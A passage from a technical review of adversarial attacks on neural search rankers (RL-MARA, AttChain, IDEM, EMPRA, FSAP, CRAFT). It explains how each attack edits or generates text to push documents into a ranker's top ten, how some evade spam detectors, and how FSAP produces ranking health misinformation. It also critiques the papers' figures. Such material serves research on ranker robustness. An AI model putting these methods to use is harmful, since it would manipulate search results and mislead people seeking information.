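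Labelling each position separately could leave a gap in the middle of a phrase. Liu and colleagues therefore supervise the sub-agent's training as a sequence labelling task, like marking names in a sentence, to get unbroken runs. This normally requires examples with correct labels, and they don't explain where these come from.

### Where the new text comes from

Existing attacks supply one edit for each labelled part of the document, so neither network writes any text. Training doesn't change these attacks. One of them, PRADA, supplies the word edits.

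The phrase edits come from PLAT, an attack on text classifiers introduced in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022). PLAT finds phrases with a grammatical parser, masks each one in turn, and ranks them by how far the classifier's confidence falls. It then replaces a phrase with a blank and has the language model BART fill the blank 5,000 times. Each new phrase can be up to three tokens longer than the old one. PLAT keeps the version that most lowers the probability of the correct label.

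Before making that choice, PLAT discards phrases that might change how a person would label the text. It uses a language model fine-tuned on examples from each class, and keeps a phrase only if it is at least as likely under the correct class as under any other. In RL-MARA, the sub-agent's labels replace the parser and the masking, and the surrogate's relevance score replaces the classifier's probability. RL-MARA can't use PLAT's filter because a search result has no class. Liu and colleagues don't mention a substitute, so ChatGPT's ratings may be the main check on what a new phrase means.

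For sentence edits, RL-MARA uses PAT. *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method to attack passage rankers. PAT writes a short text, called a trigger, one word at a time to raise a passage's score. At each step, it uses the surrogate's gradients to find promising words, and beam search keeps the ten best partial triggers. The search scores each one by adding up its relevance to the search query, its fluency, and how plausibly it fits with the passage.

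The fluency and fit requirements make PAT weaker but much harder to notice. In tests on the ranker MiniLM with six-word triggers, PAT moved 15.2% of passages from the bottom of a list of 1,000 into the top 100, compared with 33.4% without these requirements. Three annotators judged 70% of the passages with full PAT triggers to be normal, but only 12% of those with triggers made without the requirements. Even the constrained triggers can read strangely. PAT added "is known as torvolf" to a passage about the Stamp Act, which then climbed from rank 998 to 65 for a question about a volcano.

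PAT inserts its trigger at the start of the passage and leaves the original text intact. RL-MARA describes PAT as replacing a sentence instead, and the sub-agent can pick a sentence anywhere in the document. Replacing a sentence could remove words that were helping the document rank.

### Choosing the next edit

The second network, the meta-agent, selects from these edits. For each one, it receives the surrogate's internal representation of the words at that location and the sub-agent's confidence scores. It averages these over the length of the edit and outputs a probability for each edit. The attack applies the most probable edit, the surrogate processes the changed document, and the meta-agent chooses again.

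The order of RL-MARA's edits matters because the edit budget runs out before the list of edits does, so in effect the meta-agent learns which edits to include. The same edits in a different order would give the same text, because RL-MARA prepares all the edits before applying any, and no two cover the same words. Choosing edits one by one still helps, because the meta-agent can take account of those already in the document and avoid one that no longer adds much.

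RL-MARA also has no greedy acceptance step. Training penalizes edits that lower the surrogate's score, but Liu and colleagues don't describe any rule for removing them, so the networks have to learn not to choose them.

### Training the two networks

Liu and colleagues train both networks together with REINFORCE, an algorithm that runs the attack, adds up the discounted rewards, and adjusts the networks to make choices from high-reward runs more likely.

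For a simplified example with a single choice, suppose the meta-agent gives edit A a probability of 0.6 and edit B a probability of 0.4, and the attack applies A. The network computes its probabilities from a score for each edit. REINFORCE raises A's score in proportion to

reward × (1 − 0.6)

and lowers B's by the same amount. With a step size of 1, a reward of 0.64 increases A's probability from 0.60 to 0.71. If A had lowered the surrogate's score, the reward of −1 would have cut its probability to 0.40.

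REINFORCE normally picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes tries less likely edits. Liu and colleagues write that the meta-agent samples the edit with the highest probability. Taken literally, this means it always applies the edit that is currently most probable. In the example, the attack would never try B after A's success, even if B would have earned a higher reward. They may have sampled edits by probability during training and chosen the most probable one only in testing, but they don't say so.

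Training requires no calls to the target ranker beyond those used to build the surrogate, but it requires many ratings from ChatGPT. One pass over 5,000 documents could need up to 125,000 ratings if every edit changed one word. The paper doesn't report the number of passes.

### Results for documents at the bottom of the list

The main tests used 1,000 MS MARCO search queries and three target rankers: BERT, PROP (a BERT model with extra pretraining for search), and RankLLM. For each query, Liu and colleagues attacked the five lowest-ranked documents in the top 100 and five from ranks 30 to 60, with the same 25-word limit for every attack.

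The table shows the top-10 rates for the lowest documents on the BERT ranker. (The mean rank gains are hard to reconcile with these rates, so the top-10 rates are the safer measure.)

| Attack | Top-10 rate |
|---|---|
| PLAT (phrases) | 8.5% |
| PRADA (words) | 9.6% |
| PAT (sentences) | 18.3% |
| Overwriting part of the text with query words | 23.6% |
| IDEM, which inserts a sentence from a language model | 25.8% |
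| RL-MARA, one edit type per document | 23.9% |
| RL-MARA, at least one edit of each type | 30.6% |
| RL-MARA, edits in order of the sub-agent's confidence | 31.3% |
| Full RL-MARA | 36.9% |

Full RL-MARA does twice as well as PAT, the best of its three component attacks, and beats IDEM by 11 points. When limited to one edit type per document, it does slightly worse than IDEM and about as well as overwriting text with query words, so the choice of positions alone doesn't explain its lead.

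### Mixed edits or learned order?

The version that applies edits in order of confidence skips the meta-agent. It sorts the edits once and applies them from the top until the edit budget runs out. Liu and colleagues call it greedy, but it doesn't use greedy acceptance, because it doesn't test any of the edits.

Comparing this version with the one-type version gives an estimate of what mixing adds, and comparing it with the full method shows what the meta-agent adds. These are the top-10 rates for all three rankers:

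| Ranker and starting ranks | One edit type | Mixed, by confidence | Mixed, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, bottom five | 23.9% | 31.3% | 36.9% |
| PROP, bottom five | 23.0% | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| RankLLM, bottom five | 21.2% | 28.9% | 34.3% |
| BERT, ranks 30 to 60 | 82.6% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| PROP, ranks 30 to 60 | 80.2% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| RankLLM, ranks 30 to 60 | 77.9% | 85.3% | 85.8% |

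For the lowest-ranked documents, mixing adds seven or eight points and learned order adds another five or six. For documents that start between ranks 30 and 60, mixing adds about as much, but learned order adds at most two points. Perhaps learned order helps these documents less because almost any reasonable set of edits is enough for them.

Mixing could add more than 7.4 points on BERT's lowest-ranked documents. Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether the one-type version still uses the meta-agent. If it does, it should be compared with the full method, and the gain from mixing is 13 points.

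It could also be smaller, because the one-type version uses only the edit type with the highest total confidence and so may not use its whole edit budget. For example, if sentence edits have the highest total confidence but the sub-agent has labelled only one sentence, the attack changes at most ten words. Some of the gain from mixing would then come from making more edits. The paper reports neither the number of words each version changed nor the share of each edit type in the finished documents.

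The gain from learned order is the clearer result, since both versions can use the same edits. But sorting by confidence is a weak baseline. An attacker could also run greedy search on the surrogate, applying the edit with the highest gain per word in each round. Choosing 25 of 40 ready-made edits this way takes 700 surrogate scores and no model calls. Without a comparison with greedy search, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning finds better sets of edits.

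Liu and colleagues also trained the two networks on the test documents. After training, they stopped updating the networks and ran them once more over the full dataset to measure performance. They had done the same in their 2023 experiments, where they called the setup reasonable and left new documents and query groups for future work.

This setup suits an attacker who wants to promote particular documents and can train on them. In that case, reinforcement learning is a long search over known documents, and some of its advantage may come from training on each one many times. The results don't show how well the trained networks would work on new documents. If they worked badly, the attacker would have to retrain them for every new set.

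### What RankLLM is

RankLLM is a version of DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT, trained to reproduce ChatGPT's rankings of passages. Despite its name, it isn't a large language model. The training method comes from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) and is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce a larger one's output. The much smaller model ranked passages better than ChatGPT did, probably because ChatGPT's orderings are very unstable.

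In the RL-MARA experiments, RankLLM is therefore another ranker that gives each document a score. Liu and colleagues leave for future work attacks on language models that do the ranking themselves.

The attacks worked least well on RankLLM of the three rankers, and Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation from a language model makes a ranker more robust. RankLLM does seem harder to attack, even with a method that needs no surrogate. When the attack overwrote text with query words, its top-10 rate on the lowest documents fell from 23.6% on BERT to 19.7% on RankLLM. The surrogates are all BERT models and may imitate a DeBERTa ranker less well, but that probably doesn't fully explain RankLLM's robustness. The cause could be ChatGPT's rankings or the different underlying model, and testing a DeBERTa ranker trained on human labels would help to separate the two.

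### A surrogate trained on other search queries

In the main experiments, the surrogate learned from the target's ranked lists for MS MARCO queries, which resemble the ones used to train the target. A real attacker may not have such queries, so Liu and colleagues trained another surrogate for RankLLM with Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. Its MRR@10 was about 28, which is 25.7% lower than the usual surrogate's 37.86.

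Liu and colleagues report that the attack became weaker but still worked, though they show the loss only in a chart. This test is more informative than their white-box comparison because it keeps the target the same and changes only the surrogate. The white-box comparison makes the surrogate itself the target, which was also the flaw in the 2023 comparison. The surrogate in this test still had access to the target's ranked lists, however, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who can't collect them.

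The PAT experiments by Liu and colleagues tested a different mismatch, in which the surrogate imitates a ranker other than the one under attack. In attacks on MiniLM, 15.2% of the bottom passages reached the top 100 when the surrogate was trained on MiniLM's own lists, but only 6.0% did when it was trained on the lists of a large BERT ranker, though the success rate stayed at about 92%. In attacks on the BERT ranker, using the surrogate trained on MiniLM's lists cut the success rate from 93.8% to 47.2% but barely changed the share of passages in the top 100.

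### Does the naturalness reward work?

To test the naturalness reward, Liu and colleagues set its weight to zero and compared the resulting documents with those from full RL-MARA, using RankLLM as the target ranker. Five annotators reviewed 32 documents from each attack. They judged 87% of the documents from full RL-MARA to be unedited, compared with 58% of those produced without the naturalness reward and 90% of the originals. A spam detector at one of its middle settings flagged 10.6% of the documents produced with the reward and 26.3% of those produced without it.

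These results suggest that the reward works, because neither the annotators nor the spam detector was used in training. RL-MARA's lead over other attacks is less certain. Annotators judged 79% of IDEM's documents to be unaltered, and the eight-point gap amounts to two or three of the 32 documents tested per attack.

Lowering the weight made the attack stronger, up to a point. An attacker can therefore trade some naturalness for a higher rank by lowering it, but must then retrain the networks.

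### Nobody can rerun it from the paper

In 2026, Bigdeli and colleagues, who developed a later attack called CRAFT, wrote that RL-MARA's code was not public and that the paper lacked the technical detail needed to reproduce the attack faithfully. The gaps described above support the second point, since anyone rebuilding the attack would have to guess how to label the sub-agent's training examples, how the meta-agent picks edits during training, and what scale the surrogate's scores should have. That scale changes the balance between rank and naturalness, so two careful reconstructions could produce quite different edits.

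RL-MARA has no public code, which matters more than it would for a simpler attack. The evidence for learning the order of edits is a difference of five or six points between two versions of the same system, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. PLAT, PAT and the 2023 attack have public code, so others can at least check those parts. Bigdeli and colleagues describe AttChain, a later attack by Liu's group, as RL-MARA's successor and the more accessible of the two.

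## AttChain: a language model that rewrites in response to rank changes

Unlike RL-MARA, AttChain uses a large language model to write the edits, and it needs no surrogate, gradients or training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Attack-in-the-Chain* for the decision-based setting, where the attacker sees only the ranked list. The name refers to chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to work through a problem in steps. Each step of AttChain rewrites the target document and then checks its new rank.

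### One round

AttChain gives its language model anchor documents, which the target ranker places above the target document, so that the model can borrow their wording. PRADA also uses the ranker's top results, but only to train a surrogate.

Each round has four steps:

1. Sample 20 candidate anchors from the documents above the target document, favouring the highest ranks.
2. Show the language model the title and first three sentences of each candidate, and let it choose five as anchors.
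3. For each anchor, calculate how many words to change and ask the model for a rewrite that draws on that anchor.
4. Submit the five rewrites to the target ranker and keep the one that climbs furthest.

The next round starts from the winning rewrite, and the attack ends after five rounds.

The sampling in the first step follows a Zipf rule, which Liu and colleagues borrowed from studies of how people click on search results. The chance of drawing the document at rank r is proportional to

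1 / r².

For a target document at rank 98, a single draw picks the top document 61% of the time and the second document 15% of the time. Twenty draws that allowed repeats would produce only five or six different documents on average, so AttChain presumably draws without repeats. In that case, the list nearly always includes the top five documents. It includes the document at rank 10 about 80% of the time, the one at rank 20 about a third of the time, and the one at rank 50 about 6% of the time.

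The filter matters only while the target document is below rank 21. At rank 21, only 20 documents are above it, so all of them become candidates. At rank 6, only five are above it, and there is no selection left for the language model to make.

The rewriting prompt contains a general instruction to work relevant wording from the anchor into the target document, mainly near the start. It also gives the number of places the document gained in the previous round. The published prompt contains no other feedback from the target ranker, so the model isn't told which of its words helped. Liu and colleagues believe that language models can fully capture a ranker's preferences through these interactions, but one number per round seems too little for that. Much of the improvement could come simply from making five attempts and keeping the best.

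AttChain can be seen as a greedy search with unusually large steps. Changing a dozen words at once should move the score much further than swapping in one synonym, as PRADA does, so fewer edits should leave the rank unchanged. Ties can still happen, and Liu and colleagues don't explain what AttChain does when none of the five rewrites improves the document's rank.

### Where the 25 calls come from

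Five rounds of five rewrites make 25 model calls per document. Liu and colleagues report an average of 25.0 for attacks on RankLLM, the fewest of any attack they compared. This count excludes the call that returns the original ranked list, which the attacker needs to get anchors and learn the document's rank. An attacker who doesn't already have the list would need 26 calls.

An average of exactly 25.0 also looks as if it was calculated from the design rather than measured. A document at rank 4 has only three documents above it, so the next round should produce at most three rewrites. Some documents must have climbed that high before the last round, since 87.5% of those that started between ranks 30 and 60 ended in RankLLM's top ten. Unless AttChain replaces the missing rewrites in some other way, the true average should be slightly below 25.

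AttChain sends more requests to the language model than to the ranker. Each round takes one request to choose the anchors and five to write the new versions, so five rounds take 30 requests per document. The main MS MARCO tests covered ten documents for each of 1,000 search queries, so testing one ranker once would take about 300,000 requests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using a commercial model is relatively expensive.

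### How many words to change

AttChain calculates the number of words for each rewrite from the distance between the target document and the anchor:

words = (current rank − anchor's rank) ÷ starting rank × 25,

where 25 is the edit budget for the whole attack. Take a document that began at rank 98 and now stands at 60. For an anchor at rank 10, the formula gives

(60 − 10) ÷ 98 × 25 = 12.8 words.

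(The printed formula uses the rank of the document that the current round is about to produce, which nobody knows yet. The rank at the start of the round is the natural reading.)

The formula assumes that a larger gap needs more changes, and it treats every place in the list as equally hard to gain. But PRADA and the one-word attack were both less effective on documents near the top, where this formula assigns the fewest words, which suggests that those places are harder to gain. A document that has climbed from rank 98 to rank 4 gets 0.8 of a word to reach first place. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they round such numbers. If they round down, the attack may change nothing in its last rounds.

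Dividing by the starting rank also has the odd effect of allowing fewer words for a document that began further down the ranking. A gap of 20 places allows 5.1 words for a document that began at rank 98 and 16.7 for one that began at rank 30, even if both now have the same rank and the same anchor.

The language model is also only asked to keep to this limit on changed words. Liu and colleagues describe no step that counts the changed words and rejects a rewrite with too many, whereas PRADA can't exceed its limit because its program makes each swap itself.

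### Does the total stay within 25 words?

According to Liu and colleagues, the rule keeps the total number of changes within the edit budget. This holds if the winning rewrite in every round at least reaches its anchor's rank. Suppose a document moves from rank 98 to 60, 30, 12, 5 and finally 2, reaching its anchor's rank exactly each time. The gaps then add up to 96 places, so the number of words assigned over the five rounds is 96 ÷ 98 × 25 = 24.5.

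If a rewrite falls short, the next round has to pay for some of the same places again. In this invented run, the document climbs in every round but never catches its anchor:

| Round | Rank before | Anchor's rank | Words assigned | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 10 | 22.4 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 12.8 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 5.1 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 1.3 | 3 |

The assignments add up to 43.9 words, and the total passes 25 in the second round. In general, it is

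25 × (starting rank − final rank + sum of shortfalls) ÷ starting rank,

where a shortfall is the number of places by which a round misses its anchor's rank. (It is negative if the document overtakes the anchor.) The total therefore exceeds 25 whenever the shortfalls add up to more than the final rank. In the worst case for a document from rank 98, it climbs one place per round with the top document as its anchor every time, and the assignments add up to about 121 words.

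Shortfalls are probably common because the Zipf rule favours distant anchors. For a document at rank 98, about 14 of the 20 candidates come from the top 20. The first step therefore usually aims near the top, although Liu and colleagues describe the document as climbing a ladder. The formula allots 19.9 words to an anchor at rank 20 and 24.7 to one at rank 1, so the first round will often use most of the edit budget. If the document only reaches rank 40, the later rounds have few words left, and the formula doesn't account for this.

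The finished document may contain fewer changes than the assignments suggest, since a later rewrite can alter words that an earlier one changed. The program could also enforce a limit that the paper doesn't mention. Liu and colleagues don't report how many words they changed.

Bigdeli and colleagues ran AttChain from its official code with the published settings and counted the token insertions, deletions and substitutions between the original and edited text. The total was about 39 tokens on MS MARCO passages and about 32 on two smaller sets of search queries. These figures make it plausible that AttChain exceeded 25 words, but they don't prove it, because tokens can be fragments of words.

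The attacker could keep the assignments within the limit by multiplying the number of words still available, instead of the original 25, by the gap divided by the current rank. In the second round of the example, this would give 2.1 words instead of 12.8. The attack might then become weaker, and some of AttChain's reported success may depend on the extra words.

### Results and their reliability

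Liu and colleagues tested AttChain with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama-3-8B, choosing documents the same way as in the RL-MARA experiments. The table shows the top-10 rates on MS MARCO. The first three columns cover the five lowest-ranked documents in each list of 100, and the last covers documents that started between ranks 30 and 60.

| Version | BERT, lowest | PROP, lowest | RankLLM, lowest | BERT, ranks 30 to 60 |
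|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.1% | 37.5% | 31.6% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.0% | 33.2% | 27.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT-3.5, top five documents as anchors | 23.0% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 85.2% |
| GPT-3.5, equal edits per round | 32.5% | 31.2% | 28.7% | 94.5% |

With either language model, the full attack beats IDEM, the best earlier method tested. IDEM got 25.8% of the lowest-ranked documents into BERT's top ten. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's lead over Llama to its larger scale, but the two models come from different companies and were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

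The comparison leaves out RL-MARA, although mostly the same team published it earlier in 2024. The PRADA results match those in the RL-MARA paper to the decimal, so the two sets of experiments probably used the same documents. If so, AttChain with GPT-3.5 is about two points better than RL-MARA on the documents BERT ranks lowest (39.1% against 36.9%) and almost three points worse on those RankLLM ranks lowest (31.6% against 34.3%). AttChain's main advantage over RL-MARA would then be that it needs no surrogate model or training.

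The mean rank gains in the AttChain paper can't all be right. The lowest documents start at rank 98 on average, so those that reach the top ten can gain at most 97 places on average, and the rest can gain at most 87. With 39.1% in the top ten, the mean gain can't exceed

0.391 × 97 + 0.609 × 87 = 90.9.

Liu and colleagues report 91.2. For documents from ranks 30 to 60, they report a mean gain of 44.5. Documents drawn evenly from that range start at rank 45 on average, so this gain would put them at an average rank of 0.5.

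Another part of the results seems to contain a copying error. For PROP on the TREC 2019 search queries, the rows for the Llama version and for equal edits have the same six figures. The same rows appear in the version that Liu, Zhang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025. This doesn't show that the top-10 rates on MS MARCO are wrong, but they come from the same table. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs and don't report how much the runs differed.

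The rerun by Bigdeli and colleagues is therefore valuable, especially since they were promoting a rival attack and had no reason to favor AttChain. They attacked MiniLM, a smaller cross-encoder, using short passages instead of long documents. AttChain moved 34.5% of the MS MARCO passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten, and 12.2% of those ranked 996 to 1,000. The second figure is much lower than 39.1%, but those passages started about 900 places further down.

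On search queries from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tracks, AttChain moved about 35% of the passages ranked at the bottom into the top ten, nearly three times its rate on MS MARCO. The results therefore depend on the queries as well as the attack. Still, AttChain works when another team runs it, which nobody has shown for RL-MARA.

### What the ablations isolate

The largest drop came when Liu and colleagues used the top five documents as anchors instead of letting the language model choose them. For the documents BERT ranked lowest, the top-10 rate fell from 39.1% to 23.0%, slightly below the 23.6% for overwriting part of the text with query words. They conclude that the highest-ranked documents aren't necessarily the best anchors.

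The sampling rule strengthens this conclusion because the top five documents are almost always among the 20 candidates, so the model could have chosen them in the full version too. If its choices produced better results, they must often have included other documents. A document about a narrower subject, for instance, might share more with the target document and offer phrases that fit more easily.

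A smaller edit budget also doesn't easily explain the drop. Higher anchors mean larger gaps, so the formula gives the top-five version at least as many words in the first round, between 23.7 and 24.7 for a document from rank 98. But if the program enforces the 25-word limit, this version would have almost no words left for the other four rounds.

The variant may also make fewer rewrites than the full attack. Liu and colleagues write that it "rotates" the top five documents as anchors, which could mean that it uses all five in every round or a different one each round. If it uses one per round, it makes only five rewrites in total, compared with 25 for the full attack, and the drop might have little to do with which anchors are better. Using five random candidates from the sampled 20 would have been a cleaner test of the model's judgement.

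The other variant changes the same number of words in every round, whatever the rank gap. It keeps the language model, its choice of anchors and the rank checks, so the comparison is meant to isolate the effect of the word-assignment formula. For the lowest-ranked documents, this variant's top-10 rate was lower by 6.6 points on BERT, 6.3 on PROP and 2.9 on RankLLM. For documents from ranks 30 to 60 on BERT, the drop was only 0.4 points.

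Liu and colleagues take this as support for making large changes first and smaller ones later. But the two versions may not change the same number of words in total. The equal-edits version presumably changes five words per round, for a total of 25. The formula assigns many more when the document keeps missing its anchors, as in the 43.9-word example. Some of the six-point advantage on BERT and PROP could therefore come from making more changes rather than from their order. Comparing finished documents with equal numbers of changes would show whether it does.

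Neither variant removes the rounds or the feedback. To test the rounds, an attacker could ask the same language model for 25 separate rewrites of the original document and keep the one with the best rank, using the same number of model calls. If this did nearly as well, the successive rounds would add little. To test the feedback, the attacker could give the model a false number of places gained. If the results stayed the same, the model would not be learning from the ranker, and the rank checks would matter only for choosing the best rewrite.

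### How far this is still substitution

AttChain uses a language model to select where to edit and what to write in a single step, without PRADA's importance scores or synonym list. The anchor and the request to favour the opening guide the edits. The ranker's results then determine which of five complete versions is chosen. A version that climbs 40 places may contain ten changes, of which two helped and three did harm, and the attack cannot identify which.

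The language model can also insert or delete text as well as replace words, and the formula's "words" could cover any of these changes. In the one example Liu and colleagues print, a page about headaches, the model dropped "or problems with" and added "strain or pressure" as a cause. A 25-word limit therefore allows much more in AttChain than it does in PRADA.

Bigdeli and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of the original passage survives in its original order. The score was 0.9 for both AttChain and PRADA, and 1.0 for attacks that only insert text. By this rounded measure, AttChain removes or replaces about as much of the original as PRADA does. AttChain also added about 23 tokens to each MS MARCO passage, while PRADA added almost none.

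AttChain's edited passages kept less of their meaning than PRADA's. On a score that compares the original and edited texts token by token, AttChain's passages from the bottom of the MS MARCO lists scored 0.7, the lowest of all the attacks in the rerun, and PRADA's scored 0.9. Liu and colleagues had found that AttChain's documents generally stayed very similar to the originals, though PRADA's were more similar. They measured similarity as the cosine between whole-document vectors from an OpenAI model, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

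Text length probably explains part of the disagreement. Twenty-five words are about 2% of an average MS MARCO document but 43% of an average passage. Under the same word limit, an edit that is hard to notice in the document experiment can make up much of the text in the passage experiment.

The same difference between documents and passages may explain the conflicting results on detection. In Liu and colleagues' tests against RankLLM, a spam detector flagged 6.3% of AttChain's documents at its most lenient setting and 38.2% at its strictest, the lowest rates of any attack tested, compared with 16.8% and 71.8% for IDEM. Bigdeli and colleagues used the same detector on passages and found that it flagged AttChain more often than IDEM. Phrases related to the search query make up a much larger share of a short text, so a detector based on word counts would be more likely to flag it. The two teams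 also used very different thresholds.

AttChain's edited text usually reads well. Three annotators checked 50 of its documents and judged 85% to be unedited, compared with 89% for the originals. A grammar checker found almost as few errors as in the originals, and the edited text was slightly more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model. The predictability scores of edited and original text overlap so much that Liu and colleagues don't think a filter for unusual text would work. They suggest trying detectors of machine-written text instead.

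A grammatical rewrite can still change a document's meaning. Synonym lists are meant to preserve the meaning of each word, even if they often fail, but a language model that borrows from another page can add a claim the original never made, such as a new cause of headaches. Bigdeli and colleagues point out that this can defeat the attacker's purpose. For example, someone promoting a misleading health claim gains little if five rounds of borrowing from reputable pages have softened or reversed it.

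The borrowed text may even make the document more useful. The anchors come mostly from the top of the ranking, where many pages answer the search query, so their phrases can carry useful information. A page that gains a correct sentence about headache treatment deserves to rise a little for someone seeking treatments. Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge whether the edited documents answered the search queries better, so their top-10 rates may include some documents that deserved part of their rise.

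## Language models trained or prompted to write the edit directly

AttChain uses a language model to write a new version of the whole document in every round. A related group of attacks keeps the original text and inserts a sentence written by a language model. The attacker then searches over complete sentences instead of single words, and the search can be short if most of the sentences are good.

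### IDEM: hundreds of sentences to choose from

The earliest of these attacks is IDEM, from *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*. It gives the language model BART the search query, a blank and the target document, in that order, and BART fills the blank with text that connects the query to the document. BART gets no information about the ranker, so it writes only what fits the surrounding text. The attack collects up to 500 sentences of at most 12 words each.

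A separate step chooses the sentence and its position. It tries every sentence at the start, at the end and at each sentence break, and computes

score = α × coherence + (1 − α) × relevance.

Coherence is BERT's estimate of whether one piece of text plausibly follows another, and relevance is a surrogate's score. A four-sentence passage has five insertion positions, so 500 candidates produce 5 × 500 = 2,500 versions, which can all be scored without calling the target ranker.

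A poor surrogate weakens IDEM only somewhat, because the surrogate just chooses among sentences that BART wrote. With a surrogate trained on MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 search queries, IDEM moved 87.4% of the documents it attacked from MiniLM's ranks 51 to 100 into the top 10. With a surrogate trained on Natural Questions, which requires no calls to MiniLM, it moved 65.3%. The same change of surrogate reduced the rate from 81.3% to 43.4% for the attack by Wang and colleagues, which uses the surrogate's gradients to choose each token.

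Much of IDEM's strength comes from the number of candidates. With 100 sentences instead of 500, the top-10 rate fell from 87.4% to 77.9%.

Putting the search query at the start of the passage scored 86.9% without a surrogate or a language model. So the argument for IDEM depends on how hard its edits are to notice. In a small test with 32 passages per attack, annotators labeled 64% of IDEM's passages "normal", compared with 36% of those that began with the query and 69% of the originals.

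IDEM's sentences are fluent but don't always make sense. For a search about how old a baby must be to ride in a back carrier, it inserted "A child of any age can wear shoes with a sling" into a passage, which rose from rank 88 to rank 9.

### EMPRA: moving the vector of a whole sentence

PRADA shifts a word's vector and then looks for a synonym nearby. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, do something similar with whole sentences. They take the vector v of a sentence in the target document and move it towards the vector of an anchor text, which can be the search query, the top-ranked document, or the most similar sentence in that document. Each step is

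v ← v + η × clip(g, −ε, ε),

where g is the gradient of the cosine between the two vectors. Another model then turns the shifted vector back into text, by proposing a sentence, comparing its vector with the one wanted, and revising. After 25 steps, the attack inserts the resulting text and leaves the original sentence in place.

The clipping is supposed to keep every coordinate within ε = 0.01 of its starting value, but the printed formula clips each step rather than the total change. With η = 0.1, a coordinate can move by up to 0.001 per step and 0.025 in total, which is 2.5 times the stated limit.

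EMPRA needs a ranker only at the end, to choose among the candidates as IDEM does, but it has far fewer candidates than IDEM. Four sentences and three anchors give 12 texts, and placing each text at five positions gives 60 versions of the passage.

Bigdeli and colleagues call EMPRA surrogate-agnostic because the final choice can use any ranker, but a good surrogate still helps a lot. Among passages that started at ranks 51 to 100, 95.6% reached the top 10 with a surrogate trained on the target's lists, compared with 74.3% to 85.2% with four generic models trained on other data. Among passages from the bottom of a list of 1,000, 64.9% reached the top 10 with the trained surrogate, compared with 35.1% to 47.6% with the generic models. They conclude that the difference doesn't justify training a surrogate, but this conclusion is hard to accept for the bottom group.

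Putting the search query in front of the passage did slightly better than EMPRA with any of the generic models, at 86.9% and 47.8%. A single request to GPT-4, with no information from any ranker, put 65.0% of the higher group in the top ten. A new attack of this kind therefore needs to beat both simple methods or be harder to detect than they are.

### FSAP: examples in the prompt, and a whole new document

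FSAP, introduced by Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, has a language model write a new document rather than edit a target document. The attacker gives the model up to three misleading documents, each with the search query it answers, and asks for a document on a target query. The model imitates these examples without any extra training, which is called in-context learning. The examples answer the target query in the IntraQ variant and unrelated queries in the InterQ variant.

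The experiments use search topics about medical treatments from the TREC Health Misinformation tracks of 2020 and 2021. Human assessors had labelled web pages for these topics as helpful or harmful. Only 22 topics from 2020 and 27 from 2021 had at least one page of each kind, and each topic contributed at most ten pages of each kind. monoBERT, monoT5 and two OpenAI embedding models ranked the pages. The embedding models compare a vector for the query with a vector for the text.

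A document generated from scratch has no starting rank, so success rate and mean rank gain don't apply. Bigdeli and colleagues instead measure the percentage of helpful pages that each generated document outranks, then average it over documents. With GPT-4o generating the documents, InterQ averaged about 90% and reached 97.2% on monoT5 for the 2021 topics.

The high ranks don't seem to depend on the examples, since a baseline that gave GPT-4o only the topic and the position to argue did about as well, scoring up to 99.2%. Reversing the facts in a helpful page scored 59% to 72%, and rewording an existing harmful page often scored below 50%.

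A document written to answer one specific question has an obvious advantage over a news page that happens to discuss the subject. An accurate answer written by the same model might rank just as high, but the experiments didn't test this. The results show that these rankers don't recognise false claims, which they weren't trained to do. They are weaker evidence that FSAP exploits a particular weakness.

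The examples may help more with evading detection. GPT-4o, as the detector, did not flag 82.9% of the InterQ documents for 2020, compared with less than half of the baseline's. But it judged that only 67.9% of the InterQ documents took the intended misleading position, while nearly all of the baseline's did. A document that doesn't mislead contains less for a detector to find. With a smaller DeepSeek model as the writer, 97.9% of the documents went undetected, but only 31.1% took the intended position.

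These percentages limit the share that both misled and escaped detection. For GPT-4o on the 2020 topics, this share was at least 67.9 + 82.9 − 100 = 50.8% for InterQ and below 50% for the baseline. On the 2021 topics, it was between 79.5% and 85.2% for InterQ and at most 83.4% for the baseline, so the two may have been equal.

### How CRAFT turns rank changes into training data

CRAFT, which Bigdeli and colleagues published in 2026, trains a language model to write the sentence. The aim is

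Rank(q, d ⊕ v) ≤ k,

where d ⊕ v is the target document with the sentence v inserted and k is 10. This is stricter than PRADA's objective, which counts any rise. The original text has to stay intact, and the sentence must neither contain the search query nor answer it directly.

To collect examples, they took 1,000 MS MARCO search queries and ten passages for each, five from ranks 51 to 100 and five from the bottom of a list of 1,000. For each passage:

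1. The language model Qwen3-32B reads the query, the passage and the five top-ranked passages, and proposes sentences.
2. The attack inserts each sentence at different positions, and MiniLM reranks the results.
3. If no version reaches the top ten, the model sees the sentences that ranked best and writes new ones, for up to five rounds.

The method also requires coherence, which it checks by counting key terms. A sentence passes if it has at least five terms, or close equivalents, from the query and the top passages. This makes the check a relevance requirement and a mild form of the old practice of adding keywords. In the printed example, for a search about learning to fill out an income tax return, a trained CRAFT model adds a sentence about "filling out income tax returns", which is close to the query's wording, and the passage rises from rank 72 to 4.

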